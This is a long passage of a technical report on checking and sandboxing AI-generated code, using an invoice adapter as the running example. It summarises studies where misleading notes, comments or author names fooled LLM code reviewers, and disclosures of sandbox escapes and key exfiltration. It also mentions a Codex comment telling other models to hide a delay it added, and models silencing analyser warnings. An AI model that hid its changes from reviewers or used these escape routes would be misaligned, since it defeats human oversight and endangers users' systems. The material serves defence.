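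A syntax tree is the structure a compiler or interpreter builds from a program's text, with a separate entry for each import, function call and argument. Rules that work on the tree can ignore comments and spacing, and can easily check that an adapter imports only certain packages. Bandit, a Python analyser, works on such a tree, and the rules of Semgrep, which covers many languages, also follow the code's syntax. But the tree doesn't contain the values variables will have when the program runs. If the adapter takes its certificate setting from a variable in another file, a rule that looks for the word "False" inside the call finds nothing.

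Data-flow analysis follows values through a program. The version used for security, taint analysis, marks data at a source, such as a credential, and raises an alert if the data can reach a sink, such as a network call. Suppose the adapter reads the billing key from its configuration, puts it in a header, and passes the header to a function that downloads invoice PDFs from the link in each invoice. No single line looks wrong, but the analyser can trace the key through them and show that it may go to an address an outsider chose. CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, stores a program in a database and queries it for such paths across functions.

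Taint analysis is hard to apply to adapters because they have to send credentials over the network. A rule against every flow from a key to a network call would flag every working adapter, so the rule has to use the written permissions to state which key may go to which address. The analyser can also lose track of data when the code writes it to a file and reads it back, or passes it to a package the analyser has no information about.

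Another method lists what the code can reach. The analyser starts from the adapter's functions and follows every call through the packages to the system functions that open files, make connections or start other programs. *NodeShield* (2025), a system for JavaScript programs, sorts each package's abilities into seven groups: network access, file access, system information, cryptography, starting other programs, running text as code, and loading native code (code already compiled for the machine). Network access would be suspicious in a package that only formats dates but is expected in the `requests` package, and the list doesn't include the addresses a package will contact. Code in the restricted language that Odersky and colleagues designed is easier to examine for this, because it must request network access for named hosts.

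None of these methods cover code that the adapter fetches at run time. If the adapter downloads and executes a script when it starts, an analyser can flag the line that executes the script but can't examine the script, which may not exist yet. This is a more basic problem than Rice's theorem, which limits what a tool can determine even about code it has. The best response is to forbid the operations that turn text into running code, such as eval and exec in Python, since an invoice adapter doesn't need them.

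A permitted package can still contain such an operation, so it also helps to watch the program run. *GoLeash* (2025) runs a Go program through its tests in a trusted environment and records which abilities each package uses. After someone approves the record, it becomes an allowlist for later runs. An ability that the tests never triggered is missing from the allowlist, so its first use counts as a violation, whether it comes from an attack or from a legitimate but rarely used feature.

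### How often warnings match real flaws

Overall totals can make an analyser look far more accurate than it is. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two analysers with human-validated labels for 1,080 generated code samples, of which 61% were secure. Semgrep rated 60% as secure, close to the true share, and CodeQL rated 80% as secure. But only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the labels for individual samples. Calling every sample secure would also have been right 61% of the time. If a match means the correct secure-or-insecure verdict, these figures imply that CodeQL flagged about a quarter of the insecure samples and Semgrep a little over half.

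In *Broken by Default* (2026), CodeQL flagged none of 90 flaws in generated C and Python code that the researchers had confirmed with Z3, an automated prover. CodeQL's standard queries may not cover the kinds of flaws that a prover can confirm, so its miss rate on other flaws could be much lower.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) uses three sets of Python tasks to test how much the type of task matters. SecEvalPlus contains many weaknesses with no recognisable pattern in the code. BaxBench consists of web application tasks and tests the resulting programs by attacking them while they run. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had already flagged a model's solution, so it favours the analysers by design. The table gives the results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models.

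| Task set | Judge of security | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure programs that an analyser flagged | Flagged programs that were insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecEvalPlus (140 tasks) | Security tests | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| BaxBench (84 tasks) | Attacks on the running program | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| RiskyPy (73 tasks) | A language model | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |

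On BaxBench, a warning did not help predict whether an attack would succeed, because flagged programs were insecure slightly less often than working programs in general. On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged nearly all the insecure programs, but also most of the secure ones. The RiskyPy results are less certain because it was hard to judge whether a program was secure. Two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs and agreed on only 33. The model agreed with them on 84.9% of those 33.

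The researchers used Bandit and Semgrep with a standard set of rules that they didn't adjust to the tasks. Data-flow analysis or rules written for a particular adapter might have done better.

### What happens when the generator receives the warnings

The same experiment tested whether warnings can help a model while it writes. A program ran Semgrep after each new line of code. If Semgrep raised an alert, the program deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning to the user's message with a recommended fix, and let the model continue. The prompt told the model to follow the recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. The researchers call this method Steering. In a variant called Comment, the program put the warning in the code as a comment instead.

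On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, but lowered the share that worked at all from 96.3% to 82.2%. FDSP, an older method that repeatedly analyses and repairs finished programs, reached 66.2% on the first measure, but the model wrote 9.8 times as much text as it did without help, compared with 1.7 times for Steering. The analyser may account for only part of the gain, because the model reached 63.5% just by criticising and revising its own work.

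The two other models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, did not improve significantly with any method. They could often replace one component with a safer one but broke the program when a fix required restructuring. After warnings about eval, DeepSeek produced a secure, working program in 21 of 33 cases and broke none. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23.

The clearest failure came from a warning that contradicted the task. BaxBench requires its applications to accept connections from any address, because the tests reach them from outside their container, but Semgrep flags that setting. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to give the task priority. Steering reduced the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers could exploit from 32.1% to 22.2%, but mainly because more applications stopped working.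 The share that were both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

A Semgrep rule against addresses computed at run time raises a similar problem for adapters, because it covers both harmless and dangerous code. The invoice adapter may need to insert an invoice number into the billing service's address, which is harmless, but taking the whole address from an invoice link is dangerous. In 73 cases where this rule interrupted DeepSeek, the warning led it to produce a secure, working program twice and to break the program five times.

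Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted a model under Steering, and only six did so often enough to judge, so these results aren't enough to rank the rules in general. They do support sending the generator only warnings that have a clear local fix, such as using a safer parser for XML files, and that don't conflict with the adapter's permissions. The organisation should then repeat the functional tests. Lunghi and colleagues also suggest that a model could either fix a flagged line or explain why the task requires it. The explanation would help a human reviewer, who would still need to check it.

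### Analysers as judges of security

An analyser's results are poor evidence of security once a model has revised its code to satisfy that analyser. On RiskyPy, four methods that used analyser feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge found a significant security gain in only two of them.

The audit by Tessa and colleagues found that analysers overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. PromSec, one of the three methods they examined, was an extreme case. It rewrites a prompt repeatedly until the generated code produces no warnings. CodeQL rated 98.5% of its programs as secure, but 60.0% didn't work and only 13.3% passed the tests for both function and security. One program treated a web request as a different kind of object and crashed in the tests. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure, because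 code that crashes early contains few recognisable vulnerabilities.

The researchers then changed the comments that accompanied the tasks. When they reversed security advice, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", CodeQL's rating of PromSec rose to 99.4%, while the share of programs that passed the tests fell to 3.1%. When they rewrote instructions as casual questions from a beginner, the figures were 99.6% and 4.8%. A company that tracked only CodeQL's rating would have seen a slight improvement and missed the loss of most of the usable code.

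The factor of 7 to 21 doesn't measure missed vulnerabilities alone, because the tests also reject secure code that doesn't work. The audit also lists 3.0% of SafeCoder's programs as passing the tests but 10.2% as passing the tests and every other check, which is impossible if the definitions hold. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, although the direction is the same for all three methods.

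*LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) assessed C and C++ code from ten older models using only static analysers: CodeQL, Snyk Code and CodeShield. This is a practical way to examine a lot of code, but the number of warnings may be far above or below the number of vulnerabilities.

### Language models as code reviewers

A model can look for flaws that have no fixed pattern, such as a missing permission check. In *Broken by Default*, models asked to review their own flawed code for vulnerabilities identified 70 of 89 flawed programs. This suggests that a separate review is worthwhile even when the same model does it. But every program in that test was flawed, so a model that flagged every program as vulnerable would have scored 100%.

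*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewer that blocks a bad change also identifies the right flaw. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 vulnerable changes but identified the actual flaw in only 16. In one case, a reviewer objected to the way a secret appeared in the browser but overlooked a missing check that let one project access another's data. Fixing the reported problem would have left the serious one in place. CodeQL's standard security queries applied to 21 of the 31 changes and identified none of the flaws.

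The researchers' own reviewer, PRGuard, named the flaw in 22 of the 31 cases when it used the model DeepSeek v4-pro. However, PRGuard had originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws, which exaggerates its advantage over CodeRabbit. On the other 19, each reviewer named 12.

PRGuard also wrongly blocked five (10%) of the 50 harmless changes with GPT-5.5 and four (8%) with DeepSeek. Each harmless change contained the complete fix for one of the flaws. With a sample this small, the true rate for GPT-5.5 could be from about 3% to 22%. CodeRabbit wrongly blocked none, but it received only six harmless changes.

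CodeRabbit did worst on flaws whose evidence was outside the changed files, naming none of the seven. An adapter's permissions are usually defined outside its code, so a model that reviews the invoice adapter should receive them along with the code.

#### Misleading comments and notes

A model-based reviewer also reads text that an attacker may have written. The review tools CodeRabbit and PR-Agent give the model the title and description the contributor supplied. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) examined how an author's name, the wording of the task and an earlier scan result influence such reviews. In one of its cases, changing only the author's name reversed the verdict on the code.

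False reassurance from a static analyser harms a model's ability to detect vulnerabilities more than false alarms do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with analyser notes, some of which they had made up. False notes that a missing check was present reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for one model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. True notes improved accuracy by only about two points, which is weak support for the common practice of giving a model the analyser's output.

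Telling the models to distrust the notes didn't reliably help. It worked better to check each note in a separate request and then show the reviewer which claims had failed. This recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was half as large and not statistically significant.

Research on code comments is less consistent. As Liu and Gao recount, Alexopoulos and colleagues repeatedly refined misleading descriptions of code changes until they had hidden 32 of 33 vulnerabilities from review tools in production use, whereas Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a 100-sample test. The refinement may explain part of the difference, since an attacker who can try many versions needs only one that works. Another team found that separating the code from comments the model can't verify protected the model better than telling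 it to be suspicious. For the invoice adapter, the organisation can remove the comments and the generator's summary before a model reviews the code. This would also have removed Codex's comment instructing other models not to mention the delay it had added.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when harmful adapters are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 adapters, 10 of them harmful, a scanner that catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 8 harmful adapters and about 50 harmless ones.

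| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful adapters | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless adapters | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| All adapters | about 58 | about 942 | 1,000 |

Only about one in seven alerts identifies a harmful adapter, but the scanner is still useful because a person can find eight harmful adapters by examining 58 instead of 1,000. About 0.2% of the adapters without an alert are harmful, compared with 1% of all adapters. The scanner misses two harmful adapters, and nothing in their reports distinguishes them from the 940 harmless adapters without an alert.

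Adding a second filter reduces false alarms but lets more harmful adapters through. Suppose a model reviews the 58 adapters the scanner flagged, again catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, with errors independent of the scanner's. About 11 alerts remain, and six of them are real. Together, the two filters miss nearly four of the ten harmful adapters, so an organisation that uses a model to dismiss warnings should have a person check a sample of the dismissed warnings.

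The share of warnings that are correct in a benchmark doesn't predict the share at a company where flaws are rarer. On SecEvalPlus, 75% of the warnings about DeepSeek's programs were correct, largely because most of the programs were insecure. The analysers flagged 4.2% of the insecure programs and about 2% of the secure ones. At those rates, 1,000 adapters, 10 of them harmful, would produce about 23 warnings, with only about a one-in-three chance that at least one was correct. The estimate is based on only 12 flagged programs, but it shows why a company should measure the false-alarm rate on its own harmless adapters.

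### Rules that block and rules that inform

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that makes software for connecting business systems, uses model-based checks on changes to its own code. In *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code*, Cazalet says each check starts as advice to programmers. It can block a change only after it passes tests on at least five projects and at least 95% of its consistent findings are correct. The team runs each check at least three times on the same changes and counts only findings that recur in most runs. One check, meant to find changes with wide effects, reached only 45% because it treated routine maintenance as a risk to the whole system, so the team held it back.

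In one 30-day period, the checks ran about 77,000 times, and programmers rejected fewer than 0.5% of the findings as false. These figures come from the company itself, and programmers may ignore a false finding without formally rejecting it. The company's account also doesn't include the share of flaws that the checks missed.

In the invented example, a 95% standard would be very hard to meet with a rule that predicts harm. With eight real alerts, the rule would have to average less than half a false alert, or about one for every 2,350 harmless adapters. A rule that enforces written permissions doesn't have this problem because it doesn't predict harm. If the invoice adapter imports a forbidden package, it violates its permissions even if the package is harmless, and the generator can usually remove the import and try again.

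| Finding in the invoice adapter | Response | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Import from outside a short approved list | Block | The permissions settle the question |
| Use of eval or exec | Block | The adapter doesn't need them, and they can run code that nobody has examined |
| Fixed address other than the two permitted ones | Block | A syntax-tree rule can ignore links in comments |
| Certificate checks switched off by a fixed setting | Block | The adapter can't otherwise verify that it has reached the ledger |
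| String in the format of a known type of key | Block | Even a test key belongs in the configuration |
| Address computed at run time | Inform the reviewer | An inserted invoice number is harmless, but an address from an invoice may not be |
| Customer data in a ledger entry | Inform the reviewer | Some data must go there, and the list of permitted fields shows which |
| Missing check reported by a model | Inform the reviewer | The report may be wrong, or may name the wrong flaw |

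The import list should also cover Python's standard library, because the package proxy can't block modules that need no installation. For example, `socket` can open a connection and `subprocess` can start another program. The rule applies only to the adapter's own code, since the `requests` library legitimately uses `socket` internally.

Blocking rules need a way to handle exceptions, because a permission may be too narrow. MuleSoft lets people override a check or quickly withdraw one that malfunctions. For the invoice adapter, it is safer for the requester to change the written permissions and rerun the analysis than to skip the rule, because the same standard will then apply to the adapter's next version.

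The model that generates an adapter must not be able to exempt its own code from the checks. Bandit and Semgrep both let a programmer silence a warning with a comment in the code, and a model can write the same comment. The organisation should therefore configure both tools to ignore such comments in generated adapters, and keep the rules and their settings outside the workspace. One of MuleSoft's checks looks for changes that weaken other checks, such as a disabled security rule or a file added to the list that the analyser skips. In 30 days it ran on more than 2,200 proposed changes and reported 369 findings, of which programmers rejected three.

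## Tests of restricted, short-lived workspaces

A restricted workspace limits what an adapter can do, so it still helps when static analysis has failed to predict harmful behaviour and the reviewer has missed it too. Vendors usually sell these workspaces as sandboxes, which differ widely in what they block by default.

### Building a workspace for the invoice adapter

The job starts with a fresh file system, copied from a fixed image that contains Python and the testing tools. The organisation adds read-only copies of the two API descriptions and the written permissions. This keeps the generator away from a developer's other projects and saved passwords, and one job can't leave files for the next. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) describes an examination of OpenAI's GPT platform which found that one session could open files that a user had uploaded in another.

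The workspace should hold no keys that stay valid after the job ends. Anyone who copied one of its temporary test keys would get only brief access to made-up invoices.

Even those keys can stay outside the sandbox. In the service that Cloudflare (2026) documents, a proxy adds the key to each request after it leaves the sandbox. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for every sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it. During the tests, the adapter checks the proxy's certificate instead of the ledger's, so someone still has to test the certificate check without the proxy.

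This arrangement prevents the code from copying a key, but while the job runs, the code can still use the key in any request that the proxy accepts. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes a partial remedy in the sandbox of the cloud company Vercel, where rules can attach a key only to requests with a certain path and method. With such a rule, the ledger key would work only for posting an entry.

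Limits on processor time, memory, disk space and total running time stop a faulty loop or a hidden cryptocurrency miner from taking resources that other jobs need. They also give hostile code less time to explore. They do little to prevent theft, because code can send out a key in a fraction of a second.

The workspace starts with network access blocked, and the block must cover DNS lookups, which vendors don't always include. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for AI agents, offers a sandbox mode without network access. *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found that this mode still allowed DNS lookups, which an attacker could use to send out data and receive commands. Amazon replied that it intended to allow the lookups, and it advises customers who need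 complete isolation to use another mode. The amount of data an attacker could take depended on what stored data the customer had allowed the service to read.

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, had a similar gap. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the product applied its allowlist to web traffic but forwarded every name lookup without checking the list. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0 as affected. With other products, the user has to restrict network access first. In March 2026, Vercel's documentation gave unrestricted internet access as the default and described a stricter setting that blocks all network access, including name lookups.

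The invoice job then needs a few named exceptions: the package proxy, the test billing service and the test ledger. If the agent's software runs inside the workspace, it also has to reach the company that hosts the model. Each exception should apply only while the job needs it, so the job should reach only the package proxy during installation and only the two test services during the tests. Vercel suggests allowing access to the whole internet while dependencies are installed and blocking it before untrusted code runs. That is too broad for the installation step, because installation scripts are also untrusted code.

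An empty allowlist is worth testing, because Tuttle includes empty allowlists that let everything through among the known ways out of a sandbox. He also lists a trusted package service that became a relay, and OpenAI's package proxy later provides a detailed case.

### What destruction does not undo

When the job ends, the organisation copies out the adapter, its lock file, the test results and the activity log, then destroys the rest of the workspace. This prevents leftover background programs, planted files and cached keys from affecting later jobs.

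Destroying the workspace doesn't recover data that has already left it. A copied key works until somebody revokes it, so the throwaway keys should expire with the workspace. Changes to other systems also remain. If the adapter posted false entries to the test ledger, they will still be there when the next adapter is tested unless someone resets the ledger too. The adapter is also meant to leave the workspace, and any harmful code in it leaves with it.

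Some products keep more than the user might expect. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる*, a Japanese article on Docker's advice about coding agents, reports two warnings from Docker's security documentation. By default, the project folder in a Docker sandbox is the real folder on the developer's computer. An agent can therefore leave behind a changed build script or a Git hook, a script that the version-control program Git runs automatically at certain moments. Git's usual list of changes doesn't show a new hook. Docker offers an option to give the agent its own copy of the folder.

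The second warning is that supported agents in different sandboxes can all read and change a shared store of agent skills unless the user turns it off. One job can therefore alter a skill that another job loads the next day, so instructions could pass from one sandbox to another even if an organisation deletes every sandbox on time.

Destruction can also remove the evidence of an attack, so the record of activity should accumulate outside the workspace while the job runs.

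### What the code shares with its host

An operating system's kernel is the central program that controls files, memory and network connections. All other programs access these through system calls to the kernel. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the untrusted code can reach. This matters because a flaw in any shared part may let the code escape isolation.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | Main cost |
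| --- | --- | --- |
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and any files and local services that the rules don't block | Almost no time or memory, but someone has to write and maintain the rules |
| Container | The kernel, though the code sees its own files and processes | A little time to start and some storage for the image |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A small part of the kernel, because a separate program answers most system calls | Slower system calls, and some programs that don't run |
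| Small virtual machine (microVM) | The physical machine and the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines | Memory for a second kernel, and the time to start it |

Process restrictions suit a developer who wants an agent to work directly on a laptop. They fail easily if they allow everything except a list of forbidden operations. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found such a list in Google's coding tool Antigravity on macOS. The list did not block some operating system features that could run code outside the sandbox. An allowlist of operations avoids this problem, although it takes longer to write.

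Containers on a machine have separate views of files and processes but share the same kernel. Their security depends on their settings as well as the isolation method. Rabin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers ran with elevated privileges. Access to a powerful local service can also defeat the isolation. Cohen and colleagues found that agents in three coding tools could reach Docker's background service on the host and use it to do work they were not allowed to do themselves.

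gVisor puts its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. The code's requests go to gVisor, and gVisor makes a narrower set of requests to the real kernel. The extra step costs most when a job makes many system calls, such as when it installs hundreds of packages with thousands of small files. A microVM has a complete kernel of its own, so ordinary system calls never reach the host's.

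Sandbox libraries that run inside the host program share far more with it than any of these. One such library, vm2, gives untrusted JavaScript a simulated environment within the same Node.js process. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes a flaw that gave untrusted code full access to the host program when a developer used a configuration from the library's introductory page. The maintainer fixed the reported attack in version 3.11.7, but GitLab warns that broad settings can remain dangerous. Because vm2 has had a series of escapes, GitLab recommends running untrusted code in containers or separate processes.

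For the invoice adapter, gVisor or a microVM is worth the slower start, because nobody has read the code when it first runs and a few extra seconds hardly matter to a job that waits minutes for a model's answers. An organisation with thousands of very short jobs might decide differently after timing them under each method. A plain container is easier to justify if it runs on a separate machine with nothing else of value.

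None of these methods makes unrestricted network access safe. Tuttle points out that a generated program that can read private data and reach any server can send the data out without escaping its virtual machine.

### The 51 tests in SandboxEval

Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 small Python programs that do things a hostile program might try, and ran them on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff has to run code written by strangers and models. It places each job in a container under gVisor, runs the code as an ordinary user, limits its resources and time, and blocks all network traffic except to a few internal addresses the system needs. Jobs receive their data as read-only copies.

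| What the tests tried to do | Tests | Result on Dyff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read details of the system | 10 | Seven succeeded, and Dyff hid sensors, other users and other users' processes |
| Find and list folders | 6 | Succeeded, within the container |
| Read the owners, permissions and attributes of files | 3 | Succeeded |
| Move, change or run files, or change their permissions | 17 | The code could write only in two folders, one for temporary files and one for information about running processes |
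| Contact the outside world | 8 | Dyff blocked all of them, including name lookups |
| Do damage, such as filling the disk or shutting down the system | 7 | Dyff blocked all of them |

The most useful result, in the first row, was that the tests could read environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts), some of which contained keys and internal addresses. The researchers then reviewed whether the container needed them. Dyff had strict isolation and no outbound internet access, but someone had still put sensitive values inside, which reading its network rules wouldn't have revealed.

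On an ordinary research laptop, every test of outside communication succeeded, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a restricted environment blocks actions that an unprotected computer allows. The researchers didn't remove Dyff's restrictions one at a time, so the tests don't show which ones blocked those actions.

The "blocked" results are weaker evidence than they appear. To avoid real damage, the researchers often checked whether the code had permission for an action instead of running the action. For example, if code had write access to a file, they inferred that it could have changed the file. They also counted a test as denied if it didn't return the expected outcome, so a faulty test could look like a successful defence.

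None of the 51 tests searches for a flaw in gVisor or the kernel, so the suite can't show how long a workspace would withstand a skilled attacker. An organisation can use it to check that its workspace has the intended settings, which is worth doing before every job because settings change. The results come from a single installation in 2025.

### A public contest to break a sandbox

ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes a two-week contest in which Vercel offered rewards for breaching its sandbox, with a fund of $1 million and a top prize of $50,000 per report. Competitors could try to reach the host or another customer's sandbox, or to get past the firewall to a forbidden destination. Vercel runs each job in a container inside a microVM and treats the microVM as the security boundary. Its chief technology officer had already had an open-weight model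 try to escape. The model mapped the kernel inside the microVM and built tools to test possible escapes, but it did not get out.

A human competitor in Vercel's sandbox bounty apparently found a way out of its microVMs. These use Firecracker, which relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that on 3 October Vercel's chief executive confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM. Paulos Yibelo, the researcher who found it, said it gave an attacker inside a virtual machine full control of the host.

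The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) probably concerns the same flaw but gives a more limited account. It reports that a virtual machine could read the host's memory in Vercel's live sandboxes, but that running code on the host worked only in laboratory tests.

Reading memory is serious enough on a shared host, which may hold other customers' data or the keys that a proxy adds to requests. Other companies also build their sandboxes on KVM, so the flaw was not limited to Vercel. A microVM is still a sensible choice because code inside it can reach much less of the host's kernel than code in a container can. But an organisation should update the host's kernel promptly and avoid running the workspace on a machine that stores production keys.

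### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists nine controls for coding agents, based on the experience of the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The guidance contains no measurements of how many attacks each control stops, so calling a control "required" is a professional judgement.

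The team requires three controls. The first blocks network access except to known, approved destinations. The second stops the agent from writing files outside its workspace, because some files elsewhere run automatically or control where other programs send data. The third stops it from writing to configuration files, wherever they are, because these can contain commands that run outside the sandbox. The team doesn't let users approve the agent's changes to configuration files, so users have to make those changes by hand.

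The team recommends six more:

- stop the agent from reading files outside the workspace
- put the whole code editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts
- give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualisation
- ask the user every time an action would break the isolation rules
- supply secrets only when needed, so the agent doesn't hold them
- delete or renew sandboxes so that code and secrets don't build up

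The secrets control and the separate kernel should also be required for an adapter that nobody has reviewed. NVIDIA wrote for developers who work beside an agent on their own computers, where complete isolation would often get in the way. The invoice job runs unattended, so stricter rules would hinder it little.

The team wants the operating system to enforce the limits, not the agent's own software. The agent's software can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't monitor what the resulting program does or which other programs it starts. In the coding agent Cursor, for example, @IT reports that some commands ran without approval and could change what a later, approved command did. Cursor fixed the reported flaw in version 2.3 and now describes its list of approved commands as a best effort.

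Enforcement by the operating system would also have helped in NVIDIA's own test, where the malicious Go library wrote the AGENTS.md file that misled Codex. A ban on new instruction files for every program in the workspace would have stopped the library from writing it, which a rule that applied only to the agent's actions would not have done.

The control on approvals is stricter than those in most products. NVIDIA considers it inadequate for a user to approve an action once and have it allowed indefinitely. But the team also warns that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. An unattended job can avoid this conflict by refusing any action the written permissions don't cover and leaving a person to review the refusal later.

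### Three disclosures from 2026

Vercel's firewall depended on the assumption that a sandbox can send data only to the servers it contacts directly. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR used a specially made certificate to get an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one. Vercel had no fix on 13 October 2026 and told AIR it needed time to find one.

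Docker Sandboxes keeps a developer's keys outside the virtual machine. This protection assumes that the keys go only to destinations the developer has approved. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that the product recorded the approved destinations but never checked them, so an update to an approved kit (a packaged configuration for an agent) could send a key elsewhere. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

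Cohen and colleagues at the security company Pillar examined coding agents whose makers assumed that an agent confined to the project folder couldn't affect the rest of the computer. They found that trusted programs outside the sandbox, such as editor extensions, later ran or acted on files that the agent had written inside it. Their list shows fixes for five of the seven findings. Google downgraded the other two because it judged them hard to exploit.

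Each disclosure proves an attack was possible, but none shows how often attacks happen. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the Vercel flaw, though it couldn't rule that out. Peyton Kennedy, who describes discovering the Docker flaw in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, demonstrated it with a dummy key and a server on his own machine. He tested one of the 13 built-in integrations that used the same mechanism, and no one has reported a real attack.

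Severity scores don't supply the missing frequency either. Kennedy gave the Docker flaw 8.2 out of 10 under one version of the scoring system and 6.9 under a newer one. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) lists Docker's own score as 5.6. The 6.9 and 5.6 scores differ because only one of them counts damage to the account behind a stolen key.

The number of disclosures also doesn't show which product is safest. Researchers find more flaws where they look harder, and Vercel paid them to look. Pillar sells software that monitors agents on developers' computers, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Its findings are still well supported, because the tools' makers accepted them and fixed most of the flaws.

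### Credentials, approved services and output files

In all three cases, the code stayed in its sandbox and the harm came from something that was meant to cross the boundary, so a stronger virtual machine would not have helped. The same three things cross the boundary in the invoice job, and each needs its own limit.

Code in a workspace can use credentials through a proxy that adds them to its requests. In Docker's product, every sandbox on the machine can use stored keys by default, and a developer's approval for one sandbox remained in effect after that sandbox was deleted. The log recorded the redirected connection as allowed but didn't show that the proxy had added a key. For the invoice job, each key should work for only one job and one destination, and both the key and the approval should expire when the workspace does. The proxy should also record each use of a key and the destination.

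Approved services are the second crossing, and Lampson's rule that any helper program must be either trusted or confined applies to them. The organisation runs the test ledger and the test billing service itself, so it can block their outgoing traffic and stop hostile code from sending messages out through them. It can't block the outgoing traffic of the company that hosts the model, so it has to limit what it sends there, which is another reason to use made-up invoices.

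Output files leave the workspace after the tests have finished, when people are less likely to expect trouble. The organisation should copy only named files into quarantine: the adapter's source code, the lock file and the test results. It should leave behind hidden folders, hooks and editor settings, and a script can refuse the whole job if it finds any that the generator had no reason to create. Until this is done, nobody should open the workspace's folder in an ordinary code editor, because the editor may run files before the reviewer has read them. Reviewers can use a plain viewer or a second workspace instead.

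An organisation can test these limits with harmless substitutes. It can give the proxy a marked dummy key, approve one destination, change the destination in the configuration and confirm that the proxy refuses. It can also have the test ledger try to contact an outside server that the organisation owns, and place a harmless hook in the workspace to see whether it reaches quarantine. The organisation needs to repeat the tests after each update of the sandbox product, because updates can introduce new flaws. Docker introduced one on 15 September 2026 with the feature that asked developers for their consent, and the flaw remained for eleven weeks. The dummy-key test would probably have revealed it on the first day.

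## Observations of version pins, hashes and provenance in use

When a person approves the invoice adapter for production, the approval applies to one hash. This protects the company only if the hash covers everything that affects the adapter's behaviour and a program compares it with the files that production runs. In 2026, researchers found widely used tools that failed one or the other condition.

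### What the hash has to cover

The adapter's own source files are only part of what runs. Four other things can change its behaviour:

- the lock file
- the build settings, including the version of Python and the configuration file with the two permitted addresses
- the base image, which is the file system, with Python and the operating system's tools, that the build starts from
- the written permissions, from which the company sets the production network rules

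A script can hash each of the five items, list the hashes in a file called a manifest, and then hash the manifest. Suppose urllib3, one of the four packages that requests depends on, has a new release, and someone updates the lock file. The table shows the effect, using invented hashes shortened to six characters.

| Item | Approved version | After the urllib3 update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source files | 7c1e40 | 7c1e40 |
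| Lock file | a94b17 | 3df08c |
| Build settings | 58d2f6 | 58d2f6 |
| Base image | e06f93 | e06f93 |
| Written permissions | 1b83ca | 1b83ca |
| Final hash, computed from the manifest | c27a5e | 90e5b1 |

The adapter's code has not changed, but the final hash is different, so the old approval no longer applies. The reviewer can see from the separate hashes that only the lock file has changed.

The final hash covers the lock file but not the packages. If an attacker replaces only the urllib3 file on the package proxy, the final hash stays the same. The installer therefore has to hash every package it downloads and compare the result with the lock file. Python's standard installer, pip, does this if the file it installs from lists hashes, but it can't if the file lists only version numbers. The company can also pack the adapter and its packages into an image and add the image's hash to the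 manifest, so that the manifest covers the installed files directly.

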